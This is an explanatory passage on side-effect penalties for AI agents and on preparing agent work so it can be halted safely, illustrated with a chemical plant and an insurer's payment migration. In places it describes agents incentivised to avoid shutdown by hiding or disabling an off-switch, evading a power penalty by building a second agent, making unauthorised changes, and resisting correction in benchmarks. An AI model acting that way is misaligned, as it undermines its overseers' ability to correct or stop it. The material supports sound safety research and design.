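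A defender of this baseline can reply that, with look-ahead, the plant agent incurs the penalty for the release when it starts the reaction, so it doesn't need to be penalized again.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post by Victoria Krakovna, shows the problem with this reply. An agent has to drive along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, if it does nothing, it will keep moving, run a red light and hit a pedestrian. Look-ahead penalizes the agent for the collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, the collision is the default, so braking would not reduce its penalty and would probably increase it.

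The plant agent is in the same position. Suppose the batch earns 30 points and the agent foresees the release. It loses 20 points for starting, which still leaves a net gain of 10, so it starts. If it vents later, it doesn't get the 20 points back, and it loses another 24, or another 4 if only losses count.

Look-ahead does have one useful effect, which is to give the agent a reason to install an automatic vent before it starts the reaction. With the vent, the agent forecasts 4 injuries instead of 20 if it does nothing after starting, so its penalty for starting falls from 20 points to 4. It would therefore give up as much as 16 points of reward to install the vent.

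None of this helps with harm the agent didn't foresee. Suppose it puts the chance of a release at 1 percent when it starts, and so loses 0.2 points. An hour later its sensors show the release is coming. The release is now part of the default, so the agent never loses the other 19.8 points. Many runaway processes will probably be like this, since an agent that expected the harm would have had a reason not to begin.

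Being this wrong about the reaction may be a reason for the agent to ask the manager rather than try to repair the damage itself. But this agent has no incentive to do either, since it loses nothing by letting the release happen. The agent also may not have been wrong, since an unlikely event can happen even when its model of the plant is good.

The never-acted baseline does catch unforeseen harm, because the agent compares its latest forecast with a world in which the reaction never began. But it is harder to compute, because the agent has to track how long it has been running and estimate a history that didn't happen. After a year at a busy plant, that estimate would be largely guesswork. Lindner and colleagues add that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a world very different from the baseline, so an agent with a strong penalty may do nothing.

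### Relative reachability

One simple choice of d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. It treats every irreversible change alike, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach. They first define the reachability of a state y from a state x:

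R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all the ways it could behave. The discount γ is at most 1, so states that take longer to reach count for less, and a state that the agent can never reach counts as 0. The distance from the baseline is the average loss of reachability over all states x in the set S:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

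Suppose a world has ten states, all reachable in the baseline, and γ = 1. An action that makes two of them unreachable gets a penalty of 0.2, and one that makes seven unreachable gets a penalty of 0.7.

Relative reachability penalizes an agent for making states unreachable, so it weighs injuries differently from the table above. If every combination of healthy and injured among the 24 people at the plant is a separate state, each permanent injury halves the number of states still reachable. Venting injures four people and removes about 94 percent of the states, while running on injures twenty and removes all but about one in a million. Measured against the never-acted world, venting still scores better, but if the penalty for losing every state is 100 points, venting lowers the penalty by only about 6. A modest reward for finishing the batch could outweigh that difference, even though running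 on injures five times as many people.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from people. This could correct the imbalance, but it brings back some of the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. The designer supplies some extra goals, called auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't asked to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the agent could expect to earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then:

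penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the reward for the real task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale can be the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). The method relies on goals being connected. For example, a robot that wrecks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers intended. In the tests, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough.

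The vertical bars in the formula mean that every change counts, including gains. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Suppose a robot predicts that people will switch it off unless it hides in the factory. Hiding makes it better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But counting gains also raises the penalty for venting from 4 to 24 in the illustration. Lindner and colleagues describe the same drawback with an example in which a plant's AI system finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide but has an incentive not to use it. A designer would need to separate gains in the agent's own power from benefits to other people, which the formula doesn't do.

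The formula also misses delayed effects if the agent looks only one step ahead, though a longer look-ahead fixes this. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an off-switch will shut the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, whereas comparing it with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

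The penalty is also limited because it concerns the agent's abilities, not other people's welfare. Turner wrote in a comment on Vika's post that it would not register vases broken on the other side of the planet. It would count workers' injuries only to the extent that they made the agent's auxiliary goals easier or harder to achieve. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews another weakness: an agent can get round a limit on its own power by building a second agent whose power the penalty doesn't measure.

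The strength of the penalty, λ, is also hard to set. Designers could start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its job. But Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction might take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

### Undoing one's own actions

Venting is an example of offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its earlier actions. Turner and colleagues introduced the from-now-on baseline partly to prevent offsetting, which can be perverse. In the standard example, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so after collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt.

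The same problem could arise at a plant. Suppose somebody else has left a valve leaking, and the agent earns a reward for closing it, which saves 3 workers from injury. Those workers would have been hurt if the agent had never acted, so it could reduce its penalty for deviating from that outcome by opening the valve again.

Other offsetting is what people want. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the from-now-on baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The researchers therefore recommend the never-acted baseline, and would prevent the perverse kind of offsetting by changing the task reward. The agent would be rewarded for every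 moment the vase is safe, not once for picking it up.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this remedy. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also make it ignore harm that the finished work causes. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being switched off, which is the problem utility indifference was meant to solve.

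Vika also suggests a compromise, restarting the never-acted comparison whenever the agent earns a reward for its task. This could backfire at a plant where the agent earns a reward for every tonne it produces. Each reward would make the reaction part of the default, so only harm foreseen by then would affect the score.

Naiff and Goel object that the never-acted baseline makes an agent reverse its past actions regardless of the harm the reversal does. This objection is too strong if the penalty counts that harm. The score above includes the 4 workers, and the agent would leave the vent shut if opening it injured 30 people. The objection is stronger when people have come to rely on the change. Suppose an agent built a flood wall ten years ago, and its penalty counts changes to walls but not harm to the families who now live behind this one. Knocking the wall down would lower the penalty, even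 though it would expose the families to floods.

### Other people's actions

The starting-state baseline has a different fault, called interference. In a small test world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the sushi away before the customer can eat it, because nobody could restore the starting state afterwards. At a plant, such an agent might stop technicians from dismantling an old tank. The never-acted baseline avoids this because the customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had never acted.

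It also leaves out harm that other people cause. If a different company had started the runaway reaction, the three baselines would give these results, judged by the penalty alone:

| Baseline | The agent's own reaction | Somebody else's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Vent | Vent |
| Never acted | Vent | Run on |
| From now on | Run on | Run on |

The never-acted baseline builds something like the distinction between doing and allowing harm into the agent's score. Vika explains that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen. Designers who want the agent to deal with other people's accidents have to make that part of its task.

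What counts as "never acted" also depends on when the agent started. If engineers restart the software while the reaction is running, and the comparison restarts with it, the reaction is treated as already under way when the agent started. The agent then gets no penalty for letting it continue. An agent that controls long processes would need to keep its original starting point, and a record of what it has begun, through every restart and replacement.

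### When doing nothing is dangerous

Two of the baselines rely on a description of doing nothing. Doing nothing is simple and safe for a cleaning robot, but a car on a motorway crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road a crash is the default outcome at every moment, so under the from-now-on baseline an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Any damage smaller than the crash goes uncounted. The never-acted baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

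The natural remedy is a better default, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default for each task, but note that this takes time and isn't always possible. At the plant, the default might be to keep the cooling and stirring on. If that prevented the release, the penalty for running on would again be 20 points. In the invented case, only venting prevents the release, so designers would have to make venting the default. Venting would then carry no penalty, and running on would carry a penalty of 24 points, or 20 if only losses count. This gives the right answer only because people foresaw the danger and worked out the response beforehand.

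Look-ahead raises a related difficulty because it assumes that the agent takes one action and then stops. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump but can't plan its landing. The same problem would arise in an orderly shutdown if the first step raised the pressure and the second lowered it, since the agent would judge the first step as if the second would not follow. Lindner and colleagues propose including the agent's later actions in the forecast. The cautious assumption that the agent stops after one action also has some merit, as it favours plans that do little damage if interrupted.

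### The gridworld experiments

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested these ideas in gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time. Besides its interruption puzzle, *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes one in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route leaves it movable. A score hidden from the agent takes off 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. Two standard learning algorithms collected the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores.

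In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues combined the three baselines with several measures of distance. Most penalties based on the starting state made the agent take the sushi, and most of those based on the never-acted world made it put the vase back on the belt. When the penalty measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline, the agent pushed the box into the corner every time. Relative reachability and attainable utility, each with the from-now-on baseline, did well in all three worlds.

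Turner and colleagues then ran variants of their method in five worlds:

| Penalty | Keeps the box movable | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Lets a pallet reach its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Never acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| From now on, every change counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
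| From now on, only losses count | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

These results made the from-now-on baseline look like the best choice, but the door example later counted against it. The 2020 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues used the never-acted baseline instead. With exact calculation, their agent caused no side effects and didn't interfere with the sushi. A neural-network version that could handle larger worlds was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, it averaged about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

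In these worlds, stopping or undoing an action never did harm, and an agent could always avoid the damage by taking another route or leaving something alone. So the case against the from-now-on baseline at the plant rests on the reasoning about doors and red lights, not on an experiment.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Language-model agents have no built-in penalty of this kind, and recent work mostly measures their side effects or restricts their tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and any other change counted as collateral damage. For example, an agent might answer a customer's email but also add an unauthorised comment to a linked internal ticket.

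Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these changes came from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. When the request was clear, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1 percent of successful runs. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Developers have since released stronger models, so the rates may be out of date.

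This method measures whether an agent stayed within its permission, not how much harm it did, and it counts only what the agent actively changes. In the plant example, it would count opening the vent without permission as collateral damage but would record no damage if the agent left the vent shut.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by comparing each proposed action with a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring. That default is a poor guide when a dangerous process is already running.

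Controls on tools can have the same bias. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, which lets providers label a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are only advisory, but the paper also mentions a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. At the plant, such a guard would block the vent because venting causes permanent injuries, but it would let the reaction continue because there would be no action to block. To avoid this bias, the guard would have to compare the harm an action would cause with the harm that would happen without it.

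## Preparing an agent's work so that it can be halted partway

Goals and penalties can make an agent more willing to stop, but how much harm stopping does depends largely on how designers arrange the work beforehand. They have more freedom to do this in software than in a chemical plant. They can choose the order of the steps, hold some back and write down how to reverse the rest.

Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 injured customers $300 each a week, and an AI agent has to move their records and payments from an old computer system to a new one. The agent copies the records, switches off payments in the old system, sends the week's money from the new one, emails the customers and then deletes the old records. While copying, it mixes up some bank details, so one record in twenty has a stranger's account number. Once somebody notices, letting the agent continue would send more money to strangers,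 but stopping it could leave hundreds of people without their week's income.

### What stays behind when software stops

Stopping an agent does not undo the messages it has sent or the payments it has made. Jobs it scheduled on other computers may still run. If it was halfway through changing a database, some entries will be in the new format and others in the old one.

Returning the agent to an earlier state changes none of this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that removing text from an agent's prompt undoes neither a file it wrote nor a request it sent. Even the agent's own memory can be hard to clear. The paper cites an audit in which the server running the model kept working data from an abandoned attempt. That data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text no longer appeared in the prompt.

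Companies already have to undo some of what agents do. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 79 percent of respondents had reversed something an agent did.

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

*Revisable by Design* sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Applied to the insurer's agent, they look like this:

| Action | Class | How to undo it |
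|---|---|---|
| Read an old record | Changes nothing | Nothing to undo |
| Copy a record to the new system | Reversible | Delete the copy |
| Switch off old payments | Reversible | Switch them back on |
| Send a payment | Compensable | Ask the bank to return it |
| Email a customer | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Delete an old record without a backup | Irreversible | No way to undo it |

The paper calls actions that change nothing "idempotent". Elsewhere in computing, the word means that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once.

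An action can change class over time. The insurer can safely restart the old payments until payday, but after that people will already have missed a payment. An email can be cancelled while it waits in the outbox, but not once it has been sent. Each label therefore needs a time limit.

The paper also defines a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = (tools that change nothing or are reversible) / (all the tools available)

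The insurer's agent has six tools, three of them in the two safe classes, so its ratio is 0.5. Keeping a backup of deleted records would raise the ratio to 0.67 and make the job safer. Giving the agent 14 more ways to read records would raise it to 0.85 without making the job any safer. The ratio doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool or how much harm the tool can do, so it is a poor guide to whether a job is safe to start.

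According to the paper, once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what people now want, compensating for it involves some loss, however well the agent plans, and if the action was irreversible instead, the agent can't fully satisfy them. To reduce these losses, designers have to change the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel a booking, or make the agent take such actions later.

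### Putting irreversible steps last

The insurer's agent could finish all its work on one customer, including deleting the old record, before starting on the next. If someone halted it after 400 customers, it would already have deleted 400 old records. If it instead copied everyone's records before sending any payments, and deleted nothing until the end, a halt during copying would leave the old system intact.

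Late deletion helps because mistakes tend to happen early and show up late. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), using an AI model to read and classify each run. In most of the runs they could measure this way, the error entered early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through. The median gap before it showed in the result was another 67 percent of the run. An agent that takes irreversible steps during that gap is acting on a mistake nobody has noticed.

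Postponing a step has its own risks. Until the insurer deletes the old records, it holds two copies of people's medical and bank details, and either copy could leak. A month's delay may be reasonable, but the agent still has to complete the last step eventually.

### Holding actions until somebody has checked them

A staging area holds actions that an agent has prepared but not carried out. The insurer's agent could write all 1,000 payments to a queue that a person or another program has to release. Someone who compared 60 randomly chosen payments with the old records would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one wrong account number before any money moved.

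Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 system called Cordon, which puts an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. A joint check can catch things that separate checks miss, such as two payments to the same person.

Staging takes time, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Shah and Kathrotia say how much. An hour's delay would hardly matter for a weekly payment prepared the day before. At the chemical plant, holding a command to increase the cooling in a queue could cause the release. Staging therefore suits actions that can wait without causing harm, and emergency actions need a way to bypass it.

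A check can also go out of date. If a customer changes banks after the insurer checks the queue, the payment goes to a closed account. The release step should confirm that the customer's details haven't changed since the check. Designers also have to decide what happens to the queue if the agent stops. Discarding it leaves everyone unpaid, and releasing it automatically would send payments that people may have stopped the agent to prevent.

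### What a checkpoint leaves out

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, and a rollback returns the agent to it. Wu and colleagues found that checkpoints in current agent software come in three sizes. Some save only the conversation and the progress of the task. Others save the files the agent is working on, and the largest save a whole virtual computer, including running programs. None of them saves the outside world. After a rollback, the agent therefore continues from a mixture:

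state after rollback = saved parts as they were + unsaved parts in whatever state they are now + the outside world as it is now

The parts of this mixture may never have existed together. Wu and colleagues identified five problems this can cause and tested for them on 347 tasks in each of five agent systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and observed the result.

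| Problem after rollback | How it could affect the insurer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out part of the agent's own state | The agent remembers checking a file, but the file is back to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The task list shows a step as finished, but the data is from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A customer has since changed banks | 11.4% |
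| The agent chooses differently the second time | It divides customers into new groups and misses some | 67.7% |
| The agent has lost its record of an outside action | It sends payments again | 2.3% |

Lost records of outside actions were rare mainly because few of the tasks involved lasting changes to outside services. An agent that handles payments all day would have many more chances to lose such records. Saving the whole virtual computer eliminated the first two problems in these tests, but it couldn't prevent the other three.

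Some of the trouble came from vague wording in the saved state. Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, most often "now". An instruction to "pay everyone due now" covers different people after a rollback to last week. Giving an exact date and a list of customers would avoid that.

A rollback also helps little if the plan itself is wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. If the insurer's agent mixed up the bank details because it misread a column heading, it could misread the same heading again after a rollback.

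### Paying twice or not at all

The agent has to record each payment so that it can tell after a rollback what it has already sent. But if it pays first and crashes before recording the payment, it may pay again. If it records the payment first and crashes before sending it, it may never make the payment.

Wu and colleagues tested both orders, acting first and recording first, in 96 small workflows involving payments, messages and other outside changes, and forced a failure between the two steps each time. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first, so changing the order doesn't solve the problem. The figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the worst possible moment to interrupt.

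Banks and other services can avoid acting twice on the same request if each request carries a reference number and they ignore any number they have already seen. Programmers call this number an idempotency key. Wang and colleagues explain that AI agents complicate this method because a language model writes the request afresh each time. If the wording changes, so does any number computed from it. The insurer should build the number from facts that stay the same, such as the customer and the week, and store it where a rollback can't erase it.

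Wang and colleagues cite two benchmarks from 2026 that measured repeated actions. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a change that was still in progress, or that the system had delivered twice, in 56 to 74 percent of episodes. Adding reference numbers to every change cut the rate of duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. In UndoBench, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an outside effect in 53 percent of trials. Reference numbers help only if the receiving service checks them, and a service the agent's owner doesn't control may not.

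### Writing the undo steps beforehand

The idea of planning an undo step for every action comes from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published a paper on long jobs that they called sagas. A saga divides a job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If the job halts after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, then Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

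The reverse order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The insurer should stop payments from the new system before it turns the old systems back on, or some customers could receive money from both.

Compensation can fail. A stranger who received $300 may have spent it, and the bank may refuse to reverse the payment. Compensation can also do harm. Returning every payment would take money from people who received the right amount and may have paid their rent with it. Some actions have no compensation, such as emailing the details of a customer's injury to the wrong person.

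People who no longer trust the agent shouldn't depend on it to clean up. Staff or a simpler program should therefore be able to carry out the undo steps with the agent switched off.

Other 2026 systems that Wang and colleagues survey handle outside effects in different ways, and each depends on preparation that the system can't do for itself:

| System | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
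| ACRFence | Logs irreversible actions so that a restored agent doesn't blindly repeat them | Somebody having identified which actions are irreversible |
| Planarian | Records a compensating action for each remote change and runs it on rollback | Those actions existing and succeeding |
| REVISE | Redoes only the work that a changed request has made invalid | A record of which steps relied on which |

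### How far back to go

A halted job doesn't always have to go back to the beginning. *Revisable by Design* proposes returning to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what people now want. Returning to a later point would leave a conflict in place, and going back further would throw away good work and could mean undoing more actions.

The paper tests this rule on three simulated office jobs of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging travel, and publishing a report. Partway through, the user changed the request in a way that contradicted something the agent had already done. Another AI model scored the results of 1,008 runs from 1 to 5.

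| Response to the change | Quality | Earlier steps thrown away | Undo actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 |
| Continue with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 |

Going back to the earliest conflict did about as well as a full restart and threw away far fewer steps. It used more computing, about 137,000 tokens per run compared with about 117,000 for the restart. Its main advantage is that the agent undoes less, which matters when each undo action means another email or refund for somebody outside. The tools were simulated, so the runs included no failed refunds or people confused by a correction.

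The rule works badly for the insurer. If the seventh payment was the first to reach the wrong person, the agent would have to reverse all 394 payments from the seventh to the 400th, although most of them were correct. The payments don't depend on one another, so the insurer should correct only the wrong ones. REVISE's approach, which follows dependencies, suits this kind of job better.

### The transfer halted at three moments

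Suppose the agent does everything in the order described, and people find the mix-up in the bank details when the agent is 400 customers into a stage.

**While the agent is copying records**, stopping hurts nobody. The old system still pays all 1,000 customers, and the insurer can delete the 400 copies. The insurer should first check whether the new system has queued any jobs for those 400 customers, such as a welcome email or a first payment, because they could run after the agent has stopped.

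**While the agent is sending payments**, stopping it does a lot of harm. It has switched off the old payments and sent 400 new ones. About 380 have reached the right person and 20 have gone to strangers, at a cost of $6,000. Stopping the agent and doing nothing else would leave 620 people without money, counting those 20 and the 600 it hasn't reached. Letting it finish would send another $9,000 to strangers but leave only 50 people without money. If those were the only two choices, the insurer might do better to let the agent finish.

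Preparation gives the insurer a third choice. If the old system can still make payments, and a log outside the agent shows who has been paid, staff can stop the agent and use the old system to pay the remaining 620 customers. Without that log, they might switch the old system on for everyone. That would pay 380 people twice, and the insurer would have to recover $114,000 from injured customers. Staff also need to check with the bank whether the last payment before the stop went through, since the agent may have sent it without receiving a confirmation.

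**While it is deleting old records**, the agent should stop at once. All the payments have gone out by then, about 50 of them to strangers, so nobody loses anything if it stops. Staff can find the errors among the 600 surviving records by comparing them with the copies. The other 400 are already gone, so staff would have to contact all 400 customers to find about 20 mistakes. With a backup, they could have checked those records the same way.

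Stopping therefore does the most harm in the middle of the job, when the old arrangement has gone and the new one is incomplete. The insurer could shorten that stretch by switching over 50 customers at a time and checking each group before starting the next. A halt would then leave at most 50 people waiting while the old system paid everyone it still covered. The first group would also have a better than 90 percent chance of containing a wrong account number, so staff would probably discover the problem after two or three bad payments.

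Small groups slow the whole transfer and require both systems to run side by side for longer. But they reduce both the harm from stopping and the harm from continuing, which most of the other preparations don't do. A chemical plant can get a similar benefit by feeding in one ingredient slowly. If the ingredient reacts as fast as it arrives, closing the feed valve leaves little of it in the vessel to fuel a runaway reaction.

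### Between allowing and blocking

People who want to intervene don't have to choose between letting an agent continue and switching it off. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six milder interventions, shown here with examples from the insurer:

- **Pause:** hold the agent before its next payment.
- **Escalate:** ask a manager to decide.
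- **Narrow:** take away the agent's power to make payments but let it read records.
- **Modify:** correct the account number in a payment and let it proceed.
- **Defer:** hold the emails until somebody has checked the payments.
- **Roll back:** reverse something the agent has already done.

Narrowing is especially useful when stopping does harm, because it prevents new damage while leaving the agent able to help find the damage already done. Similarly, a category 2 stop leaves a robot arm's motors holding its load. Rolling back has all the limits described above, whatever software carries it out.

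Tallam's design can intervene at seven points between an agent's first plan and the final record of what it did. It blocks an action unless every relevant control approves it, so one broken control could delay a payment that a customer is waiting for. Similarly, a guard against irreversible actions would block the plant's vent. Designers should make exceptions for actions that keep an essential service going or repair damage. Tallam has tested the decision-making part, which takes a few millionths of a second, but not the complete system with a working agent.

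Agents most often escalate by asking a person for approval. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required them to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Anthropic and Perplexity have warned that people who see many such requests start approving them without reading them. The insurer's manager probably wouldn't read 1,000 payment requests carefully, but might read 20 summaries of 50 payments each.

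### How agents cope with interruption

All these preparations assume that the agent responds sensibly when someone interrupts it. Two studies from 2026 give some evidence on this, though neither tests a case where stopping does harm.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave six models 165 tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. About 60 percent of the way through each task, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. Thirty actions after a new requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 55 percent of the tasks and Mistral Large 3 about 23 percent. Most successes came within ten actions of the interruption, and agents that had not succeeded by then rarely did later.

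Developers have released much stronger models since, so these rates are probably out of date. They also don't measure how much harm the interruption itself did, because the comparison runs never received the user's update. Judging by these rates, an agent that adapts usually does so quickly, so an insurer that has changed its instructions could reasonably hand the job to a person if the agent is still struggling after about ten steps.

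The runs that failed with or without the update often used extra tokens, about 2,600 on average for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a website this wastes money, but an agent that keeps trying different actions in a half-finished payment system could add to the damage.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 invented scenarios, 67 of them about interruption. An agent failed if it didn't reliably accept a person's intervention, give it priority and respond to it. AI models judged the results. In the ratings from one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, agents failed the interruption tests 12.3 percent of the time on average. Most of the failures came from one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, which failed 91 percent of the time. The other eleven averaged about 5 percent, and three of them never failed.

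The same judge found that agents resisted or delayed correction in 84.7 percent of the runs that tested this, but GPT-5.4, the study's main judge, ranked correction among the smaller risks. The judges apparently disagreed about what counts as accepting a correction, so the 84.7 percent figure deserves little weight. The low failure rates for interruption are more believable because both judges rated interruption a lesser risk.

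Jia and colleagues' definition of failure covers how an agent responds to an interruption but not the state of its unfinished work, so an agent that froze halfway through the insurer's payments could pass. A better test for this purpose would halt an agent at random moments on a copy of the real system, then count the people left unpaid, the people paid twice, and the records lost.

### A checklist for before the agent starts

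People should complete this list before an agent begins anything it can't undo. The agent can draft the answers, but somebody who understands the systems should check them.

1. **List the outside effects.** Include messages, payments, deletions and scheduled jobs, and anything other systems will do automatically in response.
2. **Classify each one.** Write down whether it is reversible, compensable or irreversible, and when that will change.
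3. **Move irreversible steps to the end.** State what somebody must have checked before each one begins.
4. **Decide what to stage.** Name who releases it, set a limit on how long it can wait, and say what happens to it if the agent stops. Give emergency actions a way round the queue.
5. **Write the compensating actions.** Try them out, note whom they could hurt, and make sure that people can run them with the agent switched off.
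6. **Keep a log outside the agent.** Give each action a reference number that stays the same on a retry, and confirm with the receiving service before repeating anything.
7. **Find out what the checkpoint omits.** Replace words such as "now" and "the current list" with dates and names.
8. **Mark the safe stopping points.** Between them, estimate how many people a halt would hurt, and make the groups small enough to keep that number acceptable.
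9. **Keep the old arrangement working.** It should be able to take over until somebody has checked the new one.
10. **Settle who can intervene.** Say who may pause, narrow or stop the agent, and which repairs it may still make afterwards.
11. **Rehearse on a copy.** Halt the agent at several random moments, including between an action and its record, and have staff put things right.
12. **Look for any stretch with no acceptable stop.** If one remains, a named person should decide beforehand whether the job is worth that risk, and the agent shouldn't start until they have.
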